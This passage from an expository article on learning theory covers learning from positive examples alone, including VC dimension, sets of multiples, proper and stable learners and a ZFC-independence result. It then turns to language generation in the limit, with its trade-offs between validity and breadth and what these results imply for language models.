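| None | L₃₀ |

These numbers are 30/2, 30/3 and 30/5. In general, if P is the product of any m different primes, the sets L_k shatter the m numbers P/p, where p ranges over those primes. If k is a product of some of the primes, L_k contains P/p exactly when p is not a factor of k, so we can pick out any subset of the m numbers by choosing the factors of k. With the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, the shattered numbers are 105, 70, 42 and 30. Because there are infinitely many primes, the VC dimension is infinite.

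It follows that no sample size n works for every distribution. Take 4n primes with product P, and let D make the 4n numbers P/p equally likely, where p is one of the primes. Choose half of these numbers at random, and let the target be a set L_k that contains exactly the chosen half. The learner's n examples include at most n of the 2n members, so at least n members remain unseen, and the learner can't tell them from the 2n non-members. Its best strategy is to leave out every number it hasn't seen, which misses at least n of the 4n numbers. Its average error is therefore at least a quarter, so n examples can't guarantee an error of at most 10% with 90% confidence for every target.

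On such a distribution, the divisor learner only memorises its examples. Let P be the product of the 25 primes below 100, about 2.3 × 10³⁶, and let the target be L₁, so that all 25 numbers P/p are members. After five examples, the greatest common divisor is still divisible by every prime except those left out of the examples. None of the unseen numbers is a multiple of it, so the learner misses at least 20 of the 25.

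For any fixed distribution D, the divisor learner's error still falls to zero after finitely many examples, with probability 1. The greatest common divisor can shrink only finitely often, and once it stops shrinking, the guess covers every member of the target that D can produce. The number of examples this takes depends on D, and no bound holds for every distribution.

With uniformly drawn multiples, it takes very few examples. Suppose D makes all the numbers up to some very large limit equally likely. The examples are then k times some random whole numbers, and the guess is exactly right when those whole numbers have no common factor greater than 1. The chance that a prime p divides all n of them is 1/pⁿ. As the limit grows, divisibility by different primes becomes independent, so the probability of a correct guess approaches

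(1 − 1/2ⁿ)(1 − 1/3ⁿ)(1 − 1/5ⁿ) … = 1/ζ(n),

where the product runs over all primes and ζ(n) = 1 + 1/2ⁿ + 1/3ⁿ + … is the Riemann zeta function.

| Examples | Probability that the guess is exactly right |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 3 | 83.2% |
| 4 | 92.4% |
| 5 | 96.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

These probabilities don't depend on k, as long as the limit is much larger than k. Most wrong guesses occur because all the random factors are even, so the learner guesses L₂ₖ instead of L_k. An enumeration learner that uses the natural order guesses L₁ whichever of these examples it sees, so if the target is L₆, its error stays at five sixths.

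Speed can also mean identifying the concept exactly after a fixed number of different examples, whichever ones the teacher chooses. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for infinite concepts, this is possible only if there is a limit on how many items any two concepts share. If they share at most d items, d + 1 different examples are enough. The multiples don't satisfy this condition, because L₂ and L₃ share every multiple of 6. Straight lines do, because two different lines meet in at most one point, so two points identify a line.

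Even if the learner can also ask questions, no fixed number of examples and questions is enough to learn the multiples. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if m examples and questions are enough in Valiant's model for ε and δ of one third, the VC dimension is at most 9m + 1, and the multiples have infinite VC dimension. The learner could ask about 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reached k, but the number of questions would depend on k.

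Questions do help with some other classes, such as the half-planes, each of which consists of the points on one side of a straight line. The closure of a sample is the smallest convex shape that contains it. These shapes are intersections of half-planes, and they can pick out any subset of points on a circle. They therefore have infinite VC dimension, and no learner succeeds from positive examples alone. Hanneke and colleagues show that a learner that can ask questions can succeed without ever including a non-member. But questions don't help with the sets that omit at most one number, because a fixed number of questions can't find the missing number among infinitely many candidates.

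### Proper learners that spread their errors

When the closure lies outside the class, a proper learner can't guess it and must either leave out some of the examples or include items that may be non-members. Ben-David and colleagues found that a randomised proper learner can keep the resulting error small exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and a property they call *uniform exterior separability*.

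This property requires that, for every η above zero, there is a number M such that every finite sample has a list of M consistent hypotheses, possibly with repeats, at most ηM of which contain any given item outside the closure. M may depend on η but not on the sample. A learner can then pick one hypothesis at random. Every non-member of the target concept lies outside the closure, so the learner includes any particular non-member with probability at most η. If η is εδ/4, the probability that false positives contribute more than ε/2 to the error is at most δ/2. Finite VC dimension limits the false negatives.

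To show that the property is necessary, Ben-David and colleagues use a distribution that gives half its probability to an item x outside the closure and spreads the rest over the sample S. The learner sees the same kind of data whichever x it is, so its guess can't depend on x and must rarely include any given item outside the closure. They also use finite VC dimension to replace the learner's random choice with a choice from a list of limited length.

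The class of L₁, L₂ and L₃ lacks the property. After the example 6, every consistent hypothesis includes 2 or 3, so at least one of these numbers belongs to half or more of the hypotheses in any list. No proper learner succeeds on this class, but a learner that is allowed to guess L₆ does.

Their theorem also refutes a conjecture by Balas Natarajan. *Some Results on Learning* (Natarajan, 1989) studied proper learners whose guesses may never include a non-member of the target concept. Natarajan's learner guesses the smallest concept that contains the examples. The class must be closed under intersection, except when the intersection is empty, and must not have too many concepts on strings of limited length. According to Ben-David and colleagues, Natarajan conjectured that the conditions would be the same if false positives were allowed and counted as errors.

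The counterexample is the class containing {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. It is not closed under intersection, because {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} intersect in {1, 2}, which is not in the class. If the sample contains both 1 and 2 but no third number, the target must be {1, 2, i} for some i that the learner hasn't seen. The learner can guess {1, 2, M}, choosing M at random from 1,000 possibilities. Leaving out i probably adds little error, because a common i would have appeared in a large sample. Any particular wrong number has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being M, so the expected probability of a false positive is at most 1/1,000.

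A deterministic learner can get the same effect from the sample. It counts how many times 1 appears and uses the count as the third number in its guess. If 1 and 2 are both reasonably common, the count varies so much from sample to sample that no particular wrong number comes up often. If one of them is very rare, the count varies too little for this to work, so the learner guesses just {1} or {2}, even if this leaves out a number it has seen.

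To guarantee a low error, a deterministic learner that ignores the order of the data must sometimes leave out an example. Suppose such a learner always guesses a hypothesis consistent with the sample. Given one 1 and n − 1 copies of 2, it must guess {1, 2, a} for some fixed a. Let the target be {1, 2, a + 1}, and let D assign probability 1/2 to a, 1/(2n) to 1, and the rest to 2. Each positive example is then 1 with probability 1/n, so a sample of n examples contains exactly one 1 with probability greater than 1/3. On every such sample, the learner wrongly includes a, so its error is at least 1/2.

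An enumeration learner is deterministic, ignores the order of the examples and always guesses a consistent hypothesis, so it fails on this class whatever order the class is listed in. The same result follows from the closure condition, because {1, 2} is the closure of a sample but isn't in the class.

For some classes, the sample may contain no variation for a deterministic learner to use. For example, if the class consists of the sets {1, a} for all a ≥ 2, the sample may contain only copies of 1. A deterministic proper learner then always guesses the same set {1, a} for a given sample size, and D can put half its probability on that a. A learner that instead picks a at random succeeds.

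### Stable learners

Ben-David and colleagues call a proper learner *stable* if it keeps its guess when all the new examples it receives lie inside that guess. Stability is the statistical counterpart of being conservative, and an enumeration learner is stable whatever list it uses.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that a stable proper learner exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and contains the closure of every finite sample that a target could produce. An enumeration learner also needs the closure to come first among the consistent hypotheses in its list. The final segments {n, n + 1, …} meet the first two conditions but not the third. They have VC dimension 1, and the closure of a sample is the segment that starts at its smallest number. The closure learner is stable and needs 59 examples for 5% error with 95% confidence, the same number as for the initial segments. But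 no list places every final segment after all the narrower ones, so no enumeration learner succeeds.

A learner that isn't stable can succeed where stable learners can't. The deterministic learner for the class containing {1}, {2} and the sets {1, 2, i} changes its guess whenever the number of 1s changes, even if the new example fits the old guess.

Withdrawing guesses also helps if the sample size may depend on the target. Suppose each concept contains 1, 2 and every number from some a upwards, where a is at least 3. If the learner has seen only 1s and 2s after n examples, it can guess the concept with a = n. This guess shrinks as n grows, although no example contradicts it, and once n reaches the target's a, the guess contains no non-members of the target. No proper learner, even a randomised one, has a single sample size that works for every a, because for any fixed sample size, D can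 concentrate on a number so large that the learner's guess almost certainly includes it.

### A question that the axioms of mathematics leave open

The theorem about random choice left open which classes a deterministic proper learner can learn. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, proved that this can't always be settled in ZFC, the standard axioms for mathematics (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). A statement is independent of ZFC if the axioms neither prove nor refute it, assuming they are consistent.

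Their example replaces the numbers 1 and 2 in the class that refuted Natarajan's conjecture with an infinite set A. It also adds infinitely many items called markers, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The class contains every set of one item and every set consisting of A and one marker. Its VC dimension is two. The closure of any two members of A is A, which isn't in the class. To include most of A, a proper learner has to add a marker, and it must vary the marker from sample to sample so that none is a frequent false positive.

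If A is no larger than the set of real numbers, a deterministic learner can do this. It assigns a different real number to each member of A and finds a rational number with enough examples on each side. The marker depends on that rational number and how many examples lie below it. This count varies from sample to sample, so no marker comes up too often.

If A is large enough, every deterministic learner fails. The proof uses the Erdős–Rado theorem, an infinite version of Ramsey's theorem, at the suggestion of the language model GPT-6-Pro. For any learner and any sample size, A has an infinite subset on which the learner treats all samples without repeats the same way. If the learner always guesses a single item, it misses nearly everything when D spreads the target's probability over many members of this subset. If the learner always adds the same marker, D can give that marker half of the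 probability.

"Large enough" here means at least as large as every set built from the real numbers by repeatedly taking the set of all subsets. Whether a particular A is this large can depend on the axioms. Ben-David and colleagues choose an A of size ℵ_ω, the smallest size above the infinite sizes ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. In some models of ZFC, there are more real numbers than members of A, and a deterministic learner exists. In others, A is large enough for the Erdős–Rado argument, and no deterministic learner exists. A learner that picks the marker at random succeeds in all these models.

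This independence differs from the undecidability of the halting problem because it remains even if the learner may be any function, computable or not. Any lower bound on the VC dimension can be proved with finitely many items and hypotheses. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that no quantity with this property can determine in general which classes are deterministically learnable. They compare two models of ZFC that contain the same items and concepts. Any such quantity is finite in both models or in neither, but a deterministic learner exists in only one.

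None of this affects classes of numbers or strings. Ben-David and colleagues prove within ZFC that three conditions are necessary and sufficient on every domain smaller than ℵ_ω (which includes all countable domains). The class must have finite VC dimension, have uniform exterior separability, and contain the closure of each item that belongs to any of its concepts. For a countable domain and VC dimension d, a sample size proportional to 2³ᵈ/(εδ)³ is enough.

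## Producing valid examples without identifying the concept

No learner can identify every arithmetic progression of integers from positive data, because no finite set of examples shows whether the target has a smallest member. A learner can still produce new members of the target without knowing where it starts. If the examples include 5 and 11, every progression that fits them also contains 17, 23, 29 and so on.

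Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied learners with only this easier task. After each example, the learner produces one item. It *generates in the limit* if, from some step onwards, everything it produces belongs to the target and has not yet appeared in the data. As with identification, the learner need not know when it has reached that step. Every concept must be infinite, or the learner could run out of new members to produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one method generates in the limit for every list of infinite concepts, even when no learner can identify the class.

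If the class is finite, a fixed number of different examples is enough for the learner to start producing valid examples. Suppose two concepts both contain 1, 2 and 3, and one also contains the even numbers above 3 while the other contains the odd numbers above 3. They share only three numbers, so any four different examples rule one of them out. If the two concepts are instead the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings, the learner needs no examples, since every even-length string belongs to both. However, no fixed number of examples is enough to identify which of these two sets is the target.

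In these cases the learner can take its outputs from the closure of the data, but the closure may contain no unseen examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show this by adding an arbitrary finite set of extra numbers to each one-way progression. All the examples so far could be extras, so no unseen number is certain to belong to the target. A learner can still succeed by adding the difference between the two largest examples to the larger one. Suppose the target is 10, 20, 30 and so on, plus 7 and 33. If the two largest examples so far are 7 and 33, the learner produces 59, which is wrong. Once the two largest are 50 and 70, it produces 90, which is right. Its later outputs are also right, because the two largest examples will always be multiples of 10.

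### Critical concepts

That trick works only for progressions. For the general case, Kleinberg and Mullainathan modified the enumeration learner so that it keeps looking down the list for narrower concepts.

A concept is *critical* if it fits the data and is contained in every earlier concept in the list that also fits. At step t, the generating learner takes the last critical concept among the first t and produces its smallest member that has not appeared in the data. The enumeration learner instead guesses the first critical concept, which is the first concept that fits the data.

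To see why this works, suppose the target is at position z in the list. Eventually, the only earlier concepts that still fit the data are those that contain the whole target. From then on, the target is critical.

Critical concepts also form a chain from broad to narrow. If two concepts are critical, the earlier one fits the data, so by definition the later one lies inside it.

Once t has reached z and the target has become critical, the last critical concept among the first t is either the target or a concept later in the list. Any later critical concept is a subset of the target, so everything the learner produces belongs to the target. The learner still never identifies which concept in the chain is the target.

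This version of the method must determine whether one infinite concept lies inside another, which a program may be unable to do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program compares the concepts only on items up to a limit m, which it raises until the last concept that still looks critical has an unseen member within the limit. That concept may not lie entirely inside the target, but the program has checked every item up to m, and its output is one of those items.

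### The multiples of k

If the sets of multiples are in natural order and the target is L₆, the enumeration learner always answers L₁. The table shows what the critical-concept learner does.

| Step | Example | Critical concepts among the first t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | L₁ | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | L₁, L₂ | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | L₁, L₂ | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | L₁, L₂ | 2 |
| 5 | 36 | L₁, L₂ | 2 |
| 6 | 42 | L₁, L₂, L₆ | 6 |
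| 7 | 6 | L₁, L₂, L₆ | 48 |

L₃ fits all the data, but it is never critical because it does not lie inside L₂. The learner therefore uses L₂ up to step 5 and produces 2, which is not a multiple of 6. At step 6 it considers L₆ for the first time. L₆ lies inside L₁, L₂ and L₃, so the learner switches to it, and all its later outputs are valid.

Now suppose the target is still L₆ but the teacher begins with 12, 24, 36 and further multiples of 12. L₄ also fits these examples, and L₆ does not lie inside L₄, so L₆ is not critical. The learner uses L₂ until step 11 and L₁₂ from step 12. Its outputs are then valid but leave out half of the target. When 18 appears, it refutes L₄ and L₁₂, and the learner moves to L₆.

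For this class, the narrowness is temporary. Once a tell-tale set for the target has appeared, no concept in the class narrower than the target fits the data. The last critical concept must lie inside the target, so it must be the target.

### When the outputs become ever narrower

In a class without tell-tale sets, the learner may keep narrowing its outputs forever. For example, suppose the list begins with the set of all positive whole numbers, followed by B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, where Bₙ contains the numbers from 1 to n and all multiples of 2ⁿ. Suppose also that the target is that first set, and the teacher shows 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on.

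At step 5 the data are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The last critical concept among the first five is B₄, which contains 1 to 4 and the multiples of 16, so the learner produces 16. It produces 32 at the next step and 64 after that. All of these are valid, but the learner produces only 19 of the first million numbers.

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of failure *mode collapse*, in which a generator produces valid outputs from only a small part of the possible range. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that produces "this generator is good", "this generator is very good" and so on. Its sentences are all valid English, but they cover almost none of the language.

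Under the opposite requirement, full breadth, the learner now gives a whole set after each example. From some step onwards, that set must contain every unseen member of the target and nothing else. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* that this is possible exactly when the class is identifiable. The critical-concept learner achieves it for every such class.

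Their earlier paper, *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that a generator cannot achieve full breadth on a class that no learner can identify if a program can check whether any given item is among the generator's possible outputs. Every generator that produces text one token at a time meets this condition. Such a generator with full breadth would supply the negative examples that positive data lack. Once its set of outputs is correct, any item that is neither in that set nor among the examples must be a non-member. An enumeration learner could then label every item and identify the target, which contradicts the assumption that no learner can identify the class.

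Allowing the learner to miss finitely many members of the target helps with some classes. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner can succeed with this allowance when each concept has a finite part such that every narrower concept containing that part lacks only finitely many of the original concept's members. The class made up of the set of all numbers and every set that omits exactly one number satisfies this condition, though no learner can identify the class. If the full set comes first in the list, the critical-concept learner misses at most one member of any target, because no set that omits one number lies inside another.

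But if the target is the full set, the number this learner leaves out may keep changing as the missing numbers appear. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if the learner's set must eventually stop changing, allowing it to miss finitely many members doesn't make the task any easier. Even without that requirement, their condition excludes many simple classes, such as the sets of strings that finite automata accept.

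### How much of the target a learner can cover

A learner that must miss infinitely many members may still cover a large share of the target. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) put the target's members in a fixed order and measured the share of the first n that the learner ever produces, as n grows. For the learner that produces powers of 2, the guaranteed long-run share is zero. They found a different method that guarantees at least an eighth for every countable class, and raised this to a half in a later paper on partial enumeration.

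No deterministic learner, even one that knows the target, can guarantee producing more than half of the target's numbers before the teacher shows them. At almost every step, the teacher can show the smallest target number that neither has used, so the learner gets only about every second number first. The teacher must eventually show the learner's numbers too, but it can do this at rare steps, such as steps 2, 4, 8 and 16.

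Cai and colleagues reach a half with a simpler method that moves down the chain of critical concepts much more slowly. The learner considers more of the list only after its current concept has survived for a long time, and that time doubles with each extension. Meanwhile, it produces the smallest unused members of that concept. It falls behind the teacher when an example lies outside the current concept, but by then it has produced so many smaller numbers that the losses become negligible.

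A learner that makes random choices can cover 1 − 1/e of the target, or about 63%, if the teacher fixes the order of the examples in advance. Such a teacher can't respond to the learner's choices, so it sometimes shows numbers the learner has already produced. Cai and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e. They also show that a learner can meet either guarantee for any finite number of orderings of the target's members at once.

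These guarantees concern the items a learner produces over the whole run, but the concepts it uses to produce them may still have to become very narrow. In the class with B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, suppose the learner must name a concept from the class at each step, and the concept must eventually lie inside the target. The teacher can act as if the target were Bₙ until the learner names Bₙ, which contains only about one number in 2ⁿ. The teacher then shows more numbers and repeats this with a larger n. Over the whole run the teacher shows every number, so the target is the full set, yet the learner has named narrower and narrower concepts. Kleinberg and Wei show that a learner can return infinitely often to concepts that cover nearly the whole target, but for some classes it can't avoid the narrow ones in between.

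### Gaps in the coverage

Good average coverage can still leave large gaps. For example, a learner that produces every second number, but skips the k numbers after each 10ᵏ, covers half of all numbers in the long run, although its gaps grow without limit. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), also by Kleinberg and Wei, shows that for some countable classes, every learner whose outputs are eventually valid must leave arbitrarily large regions of the target almost uncovered.

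Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, calculate the best coverage a learner can guarantee in every sufficiently large interval of the target. This coverage can be any value from zero to a half, depending on the class. For items arranged in a line, a single learner can achieve the best value for every target in the class.

Language models commonly represent text as points in a high-dimensional space, where a gap might correspond to a neglected topic or style. In two or more dimensions, the best learner for one target may have to do worse on another, so the designer must choose which targets matter more. Kleinberg and Wei work out which combinations of guarantees are possible, after excluding regions that contain too few members of the target for their size.

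*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives a class for which allowing invalid outputs, however many, doesn't increase a learner's breadth. It also constructs classes for which a learner needs a particular rate of invalid outputs to succeed and can't exceed a particular coverage, whatever that rate is. These last classes are uncountable, since for every countable class a learner can cover half of the target and eventually make no errors.

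### When some members never appear

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof requires every member of the target to appear eventually, because the learner can rule out an earlier concept only when it sees a member of the target that the concept lacks. Kleinberg and Wei drop this requirement. In their setting, called *partial enumeration*, the teacher may show any infinite subset of the target.

One of their examples is the class L₂, L₃, L₅ and so on, where Lₚ is the set of multiples of the prime p. If the teacher shows only multiples of 6, L₂ and L₃ both always fit, so the learner can't tell which is the target. With the concepts listed in this order, the critical-concept learner uses L₂, because L₃ is not a subset of it. It then keeps producing 2, which is wrong at every step if the target is L₃. A learner that must choose a single concept from this class can't be safe for both targets.

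The intersection of L₂ and L₃ is L₆. L₆ isn't in the class, but every unseen multiple of 6 is a valid output whether the target is L₂ or L₃.

Kleinberg and Wei turn this into a general method. The learner goes through the consistent concepts in order and intersects as many as it can while the intersection remains infinite. If there is no limit, it intersects the first t of them at step t. Eventually, every consistent concept listed before the target contains all the data the teacher will ever show. Intersecting those concepts with the target therefore leaves an infinite set, so from then on the target is always among the concepts the learner intersects, and all its outputs belong to the target.

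A learner can eventually produce only valid examples for every countable class of infinite concepts, even when it can't safely name any one concept as the target. Suppose each concept omits exactly one number, the target omits an odd number, and the teacher shows only even numbers. The learner can never tell from the data which odd number is missing. But it can rule out more and more odd numbers by intersecting more concepts, and it eventually avoids the missing one.

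For the class of all sets of multiples, the divisor learner already finds the intersection of the concepts that fit the examples, because L_g lies inside every one of them. If the target is L₆ and the teacher shows all the multiples of 12 and nothing else, the learner ends at L₁₂. It hasn't identified L₆, but its outputs are valid because every multiple of 12 is also a multiple of 6.

The loss of data limits breadth. If the teacher shows a share α of the target, the best coverage the learner can guarantee is α/2. In the example, the teacher shows half of L₆, so the guarantee is a quarter of L₆. The target could equally be L₁₂, so the learner has to stay inside L₁₂, and it can guarantee producing only half of those numbers before the teacher shows them.

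Kleinberg and Wei also define a version of identification for partial data, in which the learner must settle on sets that contain everything the teacher shows and lie inside the target. Deleting finitely many items from all the concepts never affects whether this is possible, but it can make ordinary identification impossible. For example, take the class consisting of {0, 1, 2, 3, …} and every set that contains all the positive whole numbers except one. A learner can identify this class because 0 belongs only to the first concept, but no learner can identify it once 0 is deleted.

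### What the results imply for language models

Kleinberg and Mullainathan see the theorem as evidence about why language generation is possible. Language models clearly use the statistical regularities of text, and explanations of the models usually start from them. But the theorem holds for any order of examples, even one chosen to mislead the learner, so such regularities can't be a basic requirement for producing valid new strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the learner's early outputs, which come from concepts that are too broad, to hallucination, and its later narrowing to mode collapse. They also compare the learner to people joining a new community, who use its language too freely at first and become more conservative over time.

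*On the Limits of Language Generation* makes the same case for human feedback as Karbasi and colleagues' work on hallucination detection, because a learner with labelled data can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable class. In both cases, the labels must be complete. Full breadth is also much more than users need from a language model.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to a learner that must complete prompts, as language models do. The learner still succeeds if every prompt has arbitrarily long valid completions in every concept of the class. But a fixed number of examples no longer guarantees success, even when the class has only two concepts. For example, both concepts might contain every string that starts with *a*, while one also contains the odd-length strings that start with *b* and the other the even-length ones. A teacher can show any number of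 strings starting with *a* and then give the prompt *b*, and the learner can only guess whether the completed string should have odd or even length.

The basic model has no probabilities, so a common sentence and one that nobody would ever write count equally. *On the Limits of Language Generation* adds random examples and finds that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method needs no change. For any fixed distribution over the target, the method's chance of an invalid output falls exponentially with the number of examples. This result avoids the problem with combining several learners' outputs by vote. A valid output supports the target but also every broader concept, so a set of all strings would win every vote.

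How fast the error falls depends on the distribution and the target, and a finite training text isn't guaranteed to be long enough. The method can be very slow even on a simple class. If the multiples are listed in natural order and the target is L₁₀₀₀₀₀₃, where 1,000,003 is prime, the learner can't consider the right concept until step 1,000,003. If the first two examples are 2,000,006 and 3,000,009, their greatest common divisor is already 1,000,003, but the learner keeps producing 1 for another million steps.

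The method also needs a list of concepts that includes the target, and a way to check membership in each one. Nobody has such a list for the valid sentences of English, and training a language model means adjusting numerical weights to predict text, not searching a list. The theorem doesn't address whether this training finds a generator whose outputs are valid.
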